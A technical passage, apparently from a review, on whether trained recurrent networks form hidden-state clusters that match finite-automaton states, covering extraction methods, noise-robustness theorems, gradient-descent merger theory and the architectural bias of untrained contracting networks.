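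These fidelity figures are less impressive than they look, because the automaton takes as input the clusters that the network passes through rather than the text, so someone has to run the network first. The network computes its answer from its last hidden state, and the automaton receives the cluster of that state. High fidelity therefore shows that the clusters preserve much of the information relevant to the answer, but not that the automaton could reproduce the network's processing of the words.

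Dong and colleagues also used the automata to detect adversarial texts, which someone has altered slightly to make the classifier give the wrong answer. Such changes usually push a text only just past the boundary between the two labels. For each text $x$ they computed the ratio

$T(x) = \dfrac{P(x, y)}{P(x, \bar{y})}$

where $y$ is the label that the network chose, $\bar{y}$ stands for all other labels, and $P$ is the automaton's probability. If the ratio falls below a threshold, the method flags the text as adversarial. For the test, they took 1,000 ordinary reviews and 1,000 altered ones.

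They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen altered text has a lower ratio than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With two clusters, the AUC was between 0.57 and 0.68 on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and between 0.70 and 0.77 on IMDB reviews. With the best number of clusters, it reached about 0.85 on Rotten Tomatoes and about 0.93 on IMDB.

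The experiment did not compare the automaton with the network's own confidence, which may also be low for texts near the boundary, so it is unclear how much the automaton adds. The automata that detect best are also hard to read. For the GRU trained on IMDB reviews, two clusters gave an automaton with five states, but the eight clusters that worked best for detection gave 567 states, and ten gave 1,505.

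This method relies on a weaker form of the hypothesis than the earlier methods do. Clusters don't have to be consistent, because probabilities can represent conflicting transitions. They don't have to be entirely pure either, because the merging step takes the preceding clusters into account and can split one cluster into several states if it behaves differently in different contexts. But the sequence of clusters must contain the information that separates those contexts. If a cluster mixes favourable and unfavourable reviews that reached it through the same sequence of clusters, the automaton can only give an average of the two. Its probabilities become less extreme, and ordinary texts start to look adversarial. There should also be few clusters, at least if an analyst wants to read the result.

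### Inputs that are numbers

Recurrent networks often read measurements, such as 1.4 or 3.39, instead of symbols, which makes the alphabet effectively infinite. Slimi and colleagues handle this case by extracting lattice automata, in which each transition carries a range of numbers instead of a single symbol. They adapted the method from *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022), which builds a tree from recorded runs and merges nodes whose hidden states are close.

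The analyst first divides the possible inputs into a few classes, such as negative numbers and the rest. Runs whose inputs fall into the same classes in the same order share a path through the tree. Each point on the path stores a "box", which gives the range of values each hidden unit took there. If two runs share a path but the network accepts one and rejects the other, the classes are too coarse and the analyst has to refine them.

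The algorithm then scores pairs of boxes as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their centres, so centres in the same direction score 0 and centres in opposite directions score 2. A pair also scores 2 if only one of the two boxes is accepting. The algorithm merges pairs that score below a chosen threshold until no such pairs remain.

Slimi and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita grammars and on versions with decimal numbers between −10 and 10. The fourth grammar, which forbids three 0s in a row, becomes the rule that no three numbers in a row may be negative. In corrected results that replace their workshop figures, fidelity was 100% for all seven languages in both versions. The automaton for the three-0s language has three states instead of four because it also rejects a string when a transition is missing, so it needs no dead state.

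The automata for decimal inputs were the same size as those for 0s and 1s. The analyst supplies classes that match the distinction each language depends on, which helps explain this result. On real measurements, nobody would know the right classes in advance.

The method relies on purity, here meaning that similar hidden states come from equivalent inputs. "Similar" refers only to direction. If a network stored a running count in the length of its hidden vector, vectors for different counts could point the same way, and the algorithm would merge them whenever their outputs agreed. A mistaken merge can leave two possible next states for the same kind of input. The automaton keeps both and accepts a string if any path ends in an accepting state, so a mistaken merge usually makes it accept strings that the network rejects. If equivalent inputs instead lead to widely scattered hidden states,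 the algorithm leaves those states separate. The machine is then larger than necessary but still accepts every string that the network accepted in the recorded runs.

### Transducers for real words

Ginn and colleagues use the hypothesis to build finite transducers, which are still used in phone keyboards and other small devices because they are fast and need little computing power. Writing one by hand can take an expert about 40 hours. The network is only a means of producing the transducer, so the transducer has to be accurate but doesn't have to reproduce the network's behavior.

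Before training, an algorithm matches each input letter to the output it should produce. Ginn and colleagues then train an Elman network and collect its hidden states on both the training words and invented inputs. They need the invented inputs because a transducer only includes transitions that occurred in its data. K-means groups the hidden states into at least 50 clusters, which form the transducer's first set of states, and the splitting procedure described earlier resolves conflicting transitions.

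At adding grammatical endings to words, the transducers beat an older learning algorithm called OSTIA in 21 of 22 languages. Their accuracy matched that of expert-written transducers in Cebuano (86.5%) and Tajik (93.8%), but was well below it in Tagalog (38.3% against 77.8%) and Swahili (52.6% against 100%). At converting spelling to pronunciation, their accuracy ranged from 6% in Korean to 60% in Romanian. One reason for the low accuracy, unrelated to clustering, is that the network has to output a sound before it can use the next letter, which determines whether a "c" sounds as it does in "cat" or in "cent".

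Ginn and colleagues compare their transducers with other transducers but not with the networks that produced them, so it is hard to tell how many errors come from clustering and how many from the networks. Their comparison of training tasks also weakens their case against training networks only to accept or reject strings, because transducers from such networks were less accurate on two of the four datasets they checked but slightly more accurate on the other two.

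The method depends mainly on consistency, which the penalty on large weights promotes and splitting partly restores. Splitting only works for conflicts that occur often enough in the data. The procedure drops rarer transitions, so if a cluster mixes a common pattern with an uncommon one, the transducer will apply the common pattern to both. The method does not need the number of clusters to be small. The transducer extracted for Cebuano has 280 states, while the experts' equally accurate one has 30.

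## Why should a trained network form clusters at all?

A network that has learned a regular language perfectly must give inequivalent inputs different hidden states, but it doesn't have to give equivalent inputs similar ones. Theorists have offered two reasons why it might. First, a network can tolerate small errors in its hidden state only if there is some room around each state. Second, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, can make the hidden states of equivalent inputs more similar.

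### Room for error

The toy network for strings that end in 1 has no such room for error. A run of 0s brings its hidden state close to −1, and a 1 then lifts it only just above 0, the boundary between rejecting and accepting. After six 0s and a 1, the value is about 0.008. An error of 0.01 at the last step could make it negative, and the network would then reject a string it should accept. Longer runs of 0s leave even less room, so any amount of noise, however small, could make the network reject some string that ends in 1.

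A small change to the weights fixes this. Suppose the new hidden state is 0.4 times the old one plus 0.6 times the code for the new symbol. It is then always above 0.2 after a 1 and below −0.2 after a 0, so a gap of 0.4 separates the two states. An error of up to 0.1 at every step cannot change any answer, because each error shrinks to 40% of its size with each step and the total stays below 0.17.

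Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved more generally that if a network carries out a finite-state computation reliably despite noise, its space of hidden states must contain a separate region for each state of the minimal automaton. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (short for "discrete-time recurrent neural network"), these regions do not overlap, and each is closed (it includes its own boundary) and has a nonempty interior (it contains at least a small ball).

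The noise in the theorem has a fixed maximum size. As Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995) explain in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Casey replaces the network's exact path with every path that stays within a small distance ε of what the update gives at each step. Rounding errors in a computer are one source of such noise. The network recognises a string correctly only if all these paths end in the correct closed region, "accept" or "reject".

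Let the region for an automaton state $q$ be the set of all hidden vectors from which the network, noise included, gives the same answers as the automaton does from $q$.

1. The regions are disjoint. Any two states of the minimal automaton disagree about some continuation, and a vector in both regions would have to give both answers to it.
2. Each region is closed. If a series of vectors in the region approaches a limit, continuity of the update means that their later paths approach those of the limit. Their paths end in the correct closed region, so those of the limit do too.
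3. Each region contains a ball. When the network arrives in state $q$, noise may put the hidden vector anywhere within ε of its exact position. The network must give the right answers from all these positions, so they all belong to the region.

If two closed regions in a bounded space do not overlap, there must be a gap between them. A grid whose cells are smaller than the narrowest gap therefore never puts two automaton states in one cell. This is why quantisation with a fine enough grid will extract the right automaton from a robust network, as *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) states. The original toy network is not robust, and its two regions meet at 0. Any cell that straddles 0 mixes them, however small, which is why grids of three and five cells both failed.

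In the three-0s automaton, state A has a loop, because reading a 1 leaves the automaton in A. A network reading 1s from A must therefore stay in the region for A indefinitely. Casey also proved that a loop requires an attractor, which is a set of vectors that nearby paths approach. Tiňo and colleagues found such attractors in trained networks with two or three hidden units. Each loop had a single attracting point in or near the region of its state. A cycle through two automaton states produced an orbit that alternated between two points, and a cycle through five states produced an orbit of five points.

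Attractors are the part of the robustness argument that comes closest to predicting dense groups of hidden states, but they guarantee such groups only when the same input repeats. On a varied string, the next symbol may move the hidden state elsewhere long before it settles.

### The corrected proof

Casey's 1996 paper also contained a corollary stating that a noisy recurrent network with finitely many units can recognise only regular languages, but the proof was wrong. One error, which Maass and Orponen pointed out in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, was the claim that a closed and bounded set has room for only finitely many disjoint sets with nonempty interiors. The intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on are a counterexample, since there are infinitely many of them, none overlap, and all lie between 0 and 1. Maass and Orponen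 also objected that the corollary relied on the proof of a theorem that assumed the language was regular, which is what the corollary was meant to show.

Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, agreed that the proof was incorrect. He explained that he had relied on the theorem's proof, which was more general than the theorem as stated. He restated the theorem in the more general form he needed and proved the corollary again, keeping both conclusions.

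If the noise has a fixed size, the number of regions must be finite, because each region must be wide enough to contain the noise. The intervals in the counterexample eventually become too narrow, since they shrink towards zero length. Suppose a network has one hidden unit with values between −1 and 1, and noise can shift any hidden state, including the first, by up to 0.1. Each region then covers a length of at least 0.1, and the whole range has length 2, so there can be at most 20 regions.

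Maass and Orponen proved a broader result that also covers networks whose answers are only probably right. If the probability of a correct answer exceeds one half by a fixed margin on every string, the language must still be regular, under mild conditions on the noise. They also proved that for every regular language there is a network that recognises it without error, provided the noise stays below some limit.

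The noise must be limited, because no set of regions, however well separated, can protect against noise that occasionally shifts a vector by any amount. Maass and Sontag showed that under Gaussian noise, which can do this, a recurrent network cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0. The network would have to store the first symbol for the whole string, and on a long enough string a large shift is almost certain to erase it.

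### Separate regions are not yet clusters

Casey's theorem is about regions of the state space, whereas the clustering hypothesis is about the points that a network visits. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* notes that the regions may contain uncountably many points, but that all the finite strings together reach only countably many of them. The theorem doesn't determine how the visited points are arranged within a region.

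For example, consider a toy network with two hidden units that determines whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The first unit holds 0.2 for odd and −0.2 for even, and each update resets it to one of these values using only the new symbol and the sign of the old value. The second unit holds the running average from the original toy network, which is irrelevant to this task. The network tolerates any error of less than 0.2. Its visited states form two parallel stripes, each about 2 long, with a gap of 0.4 between them.

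K-means with $k = 2$ fails to separate the two stripes in this network because they are much longer than the gap between them. Splitting the plane between the stripes gives an average squared distance to the cluster centres of about 0.33, while cutting across both stripes gives about 0.12. K-means minimises this distance, so it favours the cut across both stripes. Each resulting cluster contains equal numbers of odd and even strings and so has the worst possible ambiguity score of 1. DBSCAN with a radius of 0.1 would find the two stripes if the sample were dense enough.

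A region can also contain several clusters, as in the hand-built Elman networks that have one cluster for every transition. The theorem only requires vectors from different automaton states to stay apart.

Blair and Pollack trained second-order networks with two hidden units on the Tomita grammars, and one of these networks formed no obvious clusters. It was trained on the fifth grammar, which requires even numbers of both 0s and 1s, and it appeared to behave exactly like a finite automaton, but a plot of the hidden states it visited showed only scattered points. They still extracted an automaton with seven states, three more than the minimum, by repeatedly dividing the visited states according to where each symbol led. This took a grid of 500 by 500 points, because one of 200 by 200 was too coarse and gave 21 states. Any gaps between the regions for different states must therefore have been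 very narrow, and an algorithm that looks for wide gaps would have had little basis for separating them.

### Networks built to be stable

Robust networks of any size exist. In *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles gave a method for setting the weights of a second-order network so that it follows a given automaton, and proved that the two accept the same strings. The hidden units are sigmoids, which map their input smoothly into the range from 0 to 1. The method sets only a small share of the weights. Omlin and Giles tested it on random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states.

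The proof by Omlin and Giles depends on making the weights strong enough. A single sigmoid unit that stores a 0 or a 1 shows why. Suppose its new value is $g(Hh - H/2)$, where $h$ is the old value, $g$ is the sigmoid function and $H$ is the strength of the weight. With $H = 8$, a value of 0.9 becomes 0.96, then 0.976, and settles at about 0.98, while a value of 0.1 settles at about 0.02, so the unit corrects small errors at every step. With $H = 3$, a value of 0.9 becomes 0.77, then 0.69, then 0.64, and drifts towards 0.5, as does a value of 0.1, so the unit gradually loses the stored bit. The unit can keep its bit only if $H$ is greater than 4. In a large network, many other units add small disturbances, and Omlin and Giles's theory requires stronger weights as the automaton grows.

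Researchers have found other constructions. Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues describe a simple one for sigmoid networks in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* reports Šíma's 1997 result that a sigmoid network can stably imitate any network of threshold units, which switch abruptly between two values.

### Do trained networks tolerate noise?

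Someone chose the weights of all these networks to make them stable, but training only rewards correct answers on the training strings. According to Carrasco, Oncina and Forcada, trained networks usually behave like finite-state machines only for strings up to a certain length. Casey's theorem doesn't apply to such networks, or to networks in which tiny differences between hidden states grow. The latter case led Kolen to argue, in *Fool's Gold*, that extraction can produce illusory machines.

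Blair and Pollack measured when their networks began to behave like automata. After 371 epochs, or passes through the training strings, their network for the three-0s language classified all of those strings correctly. But their analysis used up to 2,564 states to describe its behaviour, which suggests it was not following any finite automaton. One epoch later, the same analysis produced the correct four-state automaton, although the weights had moved a total distance of only 0.004. The networks for the second, third and seventh grammars never made this change, even after 10,000 epochs. Blair and Pollack had used Tomita's small original training sets, and they suggest that more comprehensive ones might have prevented these failures.

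In *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, a master's thesis, Marzouk proposed that stability might come from whatever makes networks generalise. He observed that the automata he extracted by clustering were still accurate on strings longer than those used to build them. His explanation is that trained networks are smooth. The smoothness of an update $f$ has a standard measure, the smallest number $L$ for which

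$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|$

holds for all hidden vectors $x$ and $y$. If $L$ is small, two vectors that start in the same cluster will stay close together when the network reads the same symbol from each. This is the consistency that extraction needs.

The size of the weights limits $L$, and some theorists also use it to explain why large networks generalise. Marzouk conjectured that finite automata tend to approximate a network well when its weights have a low spectral norm, which measures how much they can stretch a vector. If so, a small automaton would be a compressed version of the network and would indicate how complex its behaviour is. He presents his experiments as support for the conjecture but does not prove it. He didn't report the norms of his networks, so the experiments do not test the link directly.

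If $L$ is below 1, the update is a contraction and brings any two hidden states closer together whenever they receive the same symbol. Marzouk notes that the differences then shrink exponentially, but goes too far in concluding that the automaton would collapse to a single state. The most recent symbols still make a difference. The toy network for strings that end in 1 is a contraction with $L = 0.5$, and its automaton has two states. The effect of earlier symbols does fade, however. After the same ten symbols, the difference between two of this network's hidden states is about a thousandth of what it was. A contraction therefore can't robustly track whether the number of 1s is odd, since this depends on the first symbol as much as on the last. Contraction can also group hidden states by recent symbols before training.

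To keep clusters that match an automaton, a network has to bring equivalent inputs together while keeping inequivalent ones apart. A single limit on how far the update can stretch distances applies equally to both kinds of pair, so an explanation also has to include the task, which shapes the network through training.

### How gradient descent can merge two inputs

Van Rossem and Saxe's *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* offers an explanation for clustering. Suppose two equivalent inputs lead to nearby hidden vectors, but the network gives the right output only for the first. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and moving the second vector towards the first is one way to reduce it. Because the output map is continuous, the second vector's output approaches the right answer as the vector approaches the first. If this continues, the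 two inputs end up sharing one hidden state, which Van Rossem and Saxe call a merger.

To work out when mergers happen, they model the two hidden vectors as points that training can move freely. Training can also freely adjust the smooth functions that map these points to the network's outputs after each possible continuation. They approximate these functions as linear near the two points and follow gradient descent on the squared error in infinitely small steps. The model includes no noise and no penalty on large weights, so any merger in it comes from gradient descent alone.

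The model has an exact solution for how far apart the two vectors end up. If $dh$ is the difference between them, its final squared length is

$\|dh\|^2 = \dfrac{A_{\text{high}}}{2} + \sqrt{\dfrac{A_{\text{high}}^2}{4} + A_{\text{low}}^2}$

The two terms are

$A_{\text{high}} = \|dh(0)\|^2 - \dfrac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\,\dfrac{\langle \|dy_i(0)\|^2 \rangle}{\|dh(0)\|^2}$

$A_{\text{low}} = \sqrt{\dfrac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}}\,\sqrt{\langle \|y^*_{2,i} - y^*_{1,i}\|^2 \rangle}$

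Here $N$ is the number of continuations in the training data, and the angle brackets stand for an average over them. $dh(0)$ is the starting difference between the hidden vectors, and $dy_i(0)$ is the starting difference between the network's predictions after continuation $i$. The correct outputs after that continuation are $y^*_{1,i}$ and $y^*_{2,i}$. The constants $1/\tau_h$ and $1/\tau_y$ are the speeds at which training moves the hidden vectors and adjusts the output functions, respectively.

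$A_{\text{low}}$ measures how much the correct outputs for the two inputs differ. It is 0 only if those outputs are the same after every continuation in the training data. $A_{\text{high}}$ compares the starting distance with the steepness of the output functions, which is how much the predictions change for a given change in the hidden vector. If the functions are steep, moving the vectors corrects the predictions effectively, and $A_{\text{high}}$ is negative. The two inputs merge if $A_{\text{low}} = 0$ and $A_{\text{high}} < 0$, because the two parts of the formula then cancel.

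For example, suppose there are four continuations, the two speeds are equal and each output is a single number. The hidden vectors start 0.1 apart, so their squared distance is 0.01. The table gives three possible outcomes.

| Correct outputs | Starting difference in predictions | $A_{\text{high}}$ | $A_{\text{low}}$ | Final squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
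| Always differ by 1 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 2 | 1.985 |
| Always the same | 0.002 | 0.0084 | 0 | 0.0084 |

In the first row, the inputs are equivalent and their vectors merge. In the second, the inputs are inequivalent and training pushes their vectors from 0.1 to about 1.4 apart. The straight-line approximation is only reliable for nearby vectors, so the direction of this change is more trustworthy than its size. In the third row, the inputs are equivalent but their vectors do not merge, finishing about 0.09 apart. Their predictions hardly differ to begin with, so training can correct both by adjusting the output functions.

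Van Rossem and Saxe derive a rough rule for when $A_{\text{high}}$ is negative. If the initial weights are small, each update shrinks distances, by a typical factor $G$ that is less than 1. The condition for equivalent inputs to merge is then approximately

$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$

where $m$ is the length of the shorter input, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation and $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the network. Mergers should therefore be more likely with more training data, smaller initial weights and longer inputs. Long inputs merge more easily because the network has applied more updates to them, so their hidden vectors start closer together.

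### The parity experiment

Van Rossem and Saxe tested these predictions on the streaming parity task, in which a network reads 0s and 1s and outputs 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd. The minimal automaton has two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them only when it reads a 1. Their network had 100 hidden units with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. They trained it on every string of up to ten symbols.

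The network gave correct outputs on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any it had trained on. Training did not directly reward this, because a network that failed from the eleventh symbol onwards would have had the same training error.

To see how this came about, Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton after every epoch. They counted two hidden vectors as one state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the standard deviation of all the vectors. At first the automaton had only a few states, because the small initial weights kept all the vectors close together. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training string, so the network had in effect memorised its training data. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until every transition led to an existing state.

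At that point the automaton was finite, which determined the network's behaviour on strings of any length. Errors on long strings had stayed high while the training error fell, but they now dropped suddenly for all lengths at once.

During training, 103,460 pairs of inputs merged, and in every pair the two inputs were equivalent. The average distance between hidden vectors grew throughout training, so the mergers were not a side effect of all the vectors moving closer together.

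The tree that comes before the mergers needs a separate explanation, because the basic model predicts that equivalent inputs approach each other from the start. Van Rossem and Saxe attributed the delay in merging to hidden vectors moving at different speeds during training. The network applies the same weights once per symbol, so a change in the weights should move the hidden vector of a long string further than that of a short one. In a more flexible version of the model, two equivalent inputs that move at different speeds first drift apart and merge later. In the experiment, pairs with very different lengths were more likely to separate before merging, which fits this explanation.

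Parity is an especially safe test of purity because its two states always require different outputs, so inequivalent inputs have different target outputs even before any more symbols follow. In the three-0s language, however, states A, B and C all accept. If the training strings have at most ten symbols, two accepted ten-symbol strings, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, are inequivalent, but the training data contain no continuation of either. $A_{\text{low}}$ is therefore 0, and the formula allows them to merge. Shorter strings that reach the same states do have continuations in the data, and the network uses the same weights for all of them, which may prevent such mistakes. The two-point model leaves out this weight sharing, so it cannot be used to determine whether it does.

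### Leftover states and failed mergers

The final automaton had far more than two states. A standard minimisation algorithm reduced it to the correct two, so the extra states were all duplicates. As the rule predicts, pairs merged only if the shorter input had reached a certain length, so many short strings kept states of their own. Some pairs of longer equivalent inputs did not merge either. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that the two members of such a pair may never have come close enough to affect each other.

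Duplicates don't harm the network's answers, but they matter to an analyst looking for clusters. Each merged group is a very tight cluster, and one automaton state can have many of them. The theory barely constrains where these clusters lie relative to one another, since it only describes pairs of inputs that are already close. Two clusters for "odd" could lie on opposite sides of a cluster for "even". K-means with $k = 2$ might then mix the two states, whereas a large $k$ followed by minimisation could recover the right automaton.

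Van Rossem and Saxe found that whether hidden states merged depended on the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. They varied both and tested each network on 30 strings of 100 symbols. With enough data and small enough initial weights, states merged and accuracy on these long strings was perfect. Otherwise the network kept its tree of separate states and did no better than chance. Few networks fell between these two outcomes. Every network fitted its training data, so a low training error does not guarantee that hidden states will merge.

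### Other tasks and other networks

Parity is a very simple task, so Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the experiments on randomly generated automata with between one and seven states and found the same pattern. They also replaced ReLU with tanh, with similar results. Both experiments used smaller initial weights than the main one. The pattern remained, though it was less regular, even when they added a sudden jump to the output map, which breaks the assumption of continuity. They reason that nearby vectors need to have similar outputs only on average.

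The pattern carried over only partly to a transformer. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a single-layer transformer to subtract numbers modulo 96, where results wrap around as on a 96-hour clock. They found no clear sign of mergers in the number of distinct vectors in its hidden layer. They did see a rise followed by a fall in its attention matrix, which determines how much each position in the sequence draws on the others.

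This is a problem for the theory in its most general form, because the argument from continuity should apply to any sufficiently flexible network with hidden vectors. Van Rossem and Saxe point out that a transformer doesn't repeatedly update a single hidden state, so a merger can't send it back to an earlier state as it can in a recurrent network. The comparison is also imperfect, because the transformer had a different task and the count of distinct vectors depended heavily on the chosen cutoff. With a much larger or smaller cutoff, the count was either one or the maximum possible at every stage of training.

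## Do clusters show learning, if untrained networks have them too?

The merger theory treats clusters as a product of training, but Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had already found one cluster per letter in an untrained network. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) built random networks and argued that clusters arise whatever the task, because the update shrinks distances between hidden states. If he is right, clusters alone are not evidence that a trained network has learned the states of an automaton.

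### How shrinking maps sort strings by their endings

Kolen's explanation uses iterated function systems, which come from the mathematics of fractals. An iterated function system is a set of functions that each map a space into itself and can be applied one after another in any order.

His example is the Sierpinski triangle, which has three maps. Each moves every point halfway towards a different corner. One round of the maps turns a triangle into three half-size copies, a second round produces nine quarter-size copies, and so on. A point's address lists the large copy it lies in, then the smaller copy inside that one, and so on. The first entry is the map that acted last, because that map determined which large copy the point landed in.

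A recurrent network that reads a finite alphabet is an iterated function system with one map per symbol. The address of a hidden state is therefore the input read backwards. The latest symbol determines a large region that contains the state, and the symbol before it determines a smaller region inside that one.

For example, take a network with one hidden unit that starts at 0 and follows the rule

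$h' = 0.3h + 0.7x$

where $x$ is the current symbol, 0 or 1. The value of $h$ always stays between 0 and 1, so the term $0.3h$ is at most 0.3. Reading a 0 therefore puts the new value in the interval from 0 to 0.3, and reading a 1 puts it between 0.7 and 1. The last two symbols narrow this down to one of four separate intervals.

| Last two symbols | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0 to 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
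| 01 | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| 11 | 0.91 to 1 |

The last three symbols give eight intervals, each 0.027 long. These are clear clusters within clusters, although the network has had no training and has no task.

Shrinking alone does not produce the gaps. The averaging toy network is also a contraction, but its evenly spaced values leave no gap between the two regions. Tiňo and Hammer, in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that the regions are guaranteed to be separate if changing the symbol shifts the input to the hidden units by more than any change in the old hidden state could. In the new example, changing the symbol can shift this input by 0.7, while changing the old state can shift it by at most 0.3. In the averaging network, both figures are 1.

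### Kolen's random networks

Kolen tested his explanation on Reber's grammar. He took an untrained network with two hidden units and drew its weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. He then fed it every string of up to eight letters that the grammar allows and plotted the hidden states for each node. The states formed clumps, and a cluster tree grouped together strings with the same last two letters.

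The clumps match the nodes because, in this grammar, the last two letters always identify the node, although the last letter alone never does. In the table, B marks the start of the string.

| Node | Possible last two letters |
|---|---|
| 1 | BT, TS, SS |
| 2 | BP, PT, TT, XT, XX, PX |
| 3 | TX, SX, VP |
| 4 | PV, TV, XV |
| 5 | XS, PS, VV |

Any network that keeps these 18 endings apart therefore keeps the nodes apart too. Kolen's network does so because, with the weights he lists, each update shrinks the distance between any two states to at most about 27% of its size. A random second-order network, whose recurrent weights differ from letter to letter, gave similar results.

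Kolen concluded that training mainly adjusts the output map to suit clusters that are already there. If a random network gives each ending its own region, there is always an output map that labels the regions correctly. He also suggested that much of the training time goes to moving the regions for different letters apart, because training usually starts from small weights.

The demonstration shows only one random draw for each kind of network, and it gives plots and one cluster tree but no score for how well the clusters match the nodes. But the reasoning does not depend on the draw. If the last two letters determine the node, lumpy, pure and consistent clusters can all appear without training, which undermines the Reber experiments as evidence of learning.

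### What training changed in the Reber networks

However, sorting by recent letters cannot explain everything in those experiments. Strings ending in XS and VV are equivalent because both lead to node 5, but a random network keeps them apart because their last letters differ. With Kolen's weights, the first hidden unit is always below 0.2 after an S and above 0.55 after a V. In the trained network with three hidden units, strings with these endings belonged to the same large group.

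Servan-Schreiber and colleagues drew cluster trees at several points in training, using the smaller version of the grammar. Before training, each letter's cluster had subgroups for earlier letters. After 100 passes through the data, letters that required similar predictions were closer together, and the information about earlier letters had almost disappeared. The network's predictions after the first S and after the second differed by no more than 0.01. By about 700 passes, the network distinguished the two, and the second S was grouped with the second V, which also ends the string.

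Training therefore first erased some of the history that the untrained network kept, and then built up distinctions that the task needed. But Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1989), in *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, point out that training doesn't reward a network for separating different routes to the same node. They attribute the subgroups inside each node to the recurrent architecture instead, much as Kolen later did for the clusters as a whole.

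### Small weights mean a short memory

Later work turned Kolen's observation into theorems. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider a network whose updates all shrink distances by a factor of $L$ or less, with $L$ below 1. If two strings end in the same $n$ symbols, their hidden states $h$ and $h'$ satisfy

$\|h - h'\| \le L^n D$

where $D$ is the greatest possible distance between two hidden states. The bound holds however different the beginnings of the two strings are.

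Small weights are enough to make the update a contraction. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so the update contracts whenever the recurrent weights stretch every vector by less than a factor of four. The slope of tanh can reach 1, so with tanh the weights themselves must shrink every vector. Researchers commonly start training from small weights, so the network tends to group inputs by their recent symbols even before it learns. Tiňo and his co-authors call this tendency the architectural bias of recurrent networks, a term they take from Christiansen and Chater's *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999).

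A definite memory machine is one whose output depends only on the last $m$ symbols, for some fixed $m$. In *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, Hammer and Tiňo (2003) proved that such a machine can approximate any contracting network as closely as desired, on inputs of any length. Conversely, every definite memory machine can be simulated by some contracting network.

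Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, give the memory length that is enough to keep the output error below $\varepsilon$:

$m = \log_L \dfrac{\varepsilon}{\kappa D}$

Here $\kappa$, the steepness of the output map, is the most the output can change per unit of change in the hidden state. The one-unit example has $L = 0.3$ and $D = 1$. With $\kappa = 5$ and a permitted error of 0.01, the formula gives 5.2, so the last six symbols determine the output to within 0.01.

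They also argue that a large enough random network almost surely gives all strings of length $m$ different hidden states. A suitable output map can turn this network into any machine with memory length $m$. This supports Kolen's claim that adjusting the output map can be enough, but only for tasks that need a fixed amount of recent history.

### How much prediction an untrained network can do

Tiňo and colleagues measured how well these ready-made clusters predict the next symbol. They ran a training sequence through an Elman network with 16 hidden units, grouped its hidden states with k-means, and counted which symbols followed each cluster. They then used those counts to make predictions, instead of the network's own output map. They did this before and after training, with up to 300 clusters and ten runs per task.

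One task was to predict changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, coded as four symbols. Recent changes are a good guide to the next one. The other task was to predict symbols in strings from an artificial language. Each string consists of 1s and 2s followed by matching 3s and 4s in reverse order, such as 1243. Predicting the second half of a string requires remembering the whole first half.

The table gives the average surprise per symbol in the test sequence, where 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is the score for guessing uniformly among the four symbols. The researchers included a variable-length Markov model for comparison, which predicts from recent symbols alone, using a longer history only where that improves prediction.

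| Predictor | Laser | Mirrored language |
|---|---|---|
| Best variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained networks | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Clusters from trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |

On the laser data, the untrained clusters did nearly as well as the trained networks. An analyst who saw only the trained clusters could have credited training with structure that was there before it. Training made a much larger difference on the mirrored language, where the trained networks closed about four-fifths of the gap between the untrained clusters' score and the best possible score of 0.477.

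### Where recent symbols are not enough

A contraction cannot robustly track parity, and its clusters mix odd and even strings. In the one-unit example, the strings 011 and 111 lead to the states 0.91 and 0.973, which both lie in the interval for the ending 11, but 011 has an even number of 1s and 111 has an odd number. Finer intervals don't help, because an extra 1 before any ten-symbol ending changes the parity but moves the hidden state by less than 0.00001. Among all strings of a given length greater than ten, half of those with any given ten-symbol ending are odd and half are even, so clusters based on these endings have an ambiguity of 1.

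*Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) describes a similar limit for reservoir networks, whose recurrent weights stay random while training adjusts only the output map. Contracting reservoir networks cannot implement every finite-state machine, although recurrent networks in general can.

Languages differ in how far recent symbols settle the automaton state, and the choice of test strings matters too.

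| Language and test strings | Do the last few symbols settle the state? |
|---|---|
| Strings that end in 1 | Yes, the last one does |
| Reber's grammar, valid strings only | Yes, the last two do |
| Three-0s language, accepted strings only | Yes, the last two do |
| Three-0s language, all strings | No, because 000 may have occurred long before |
| Parity, all strings | No |

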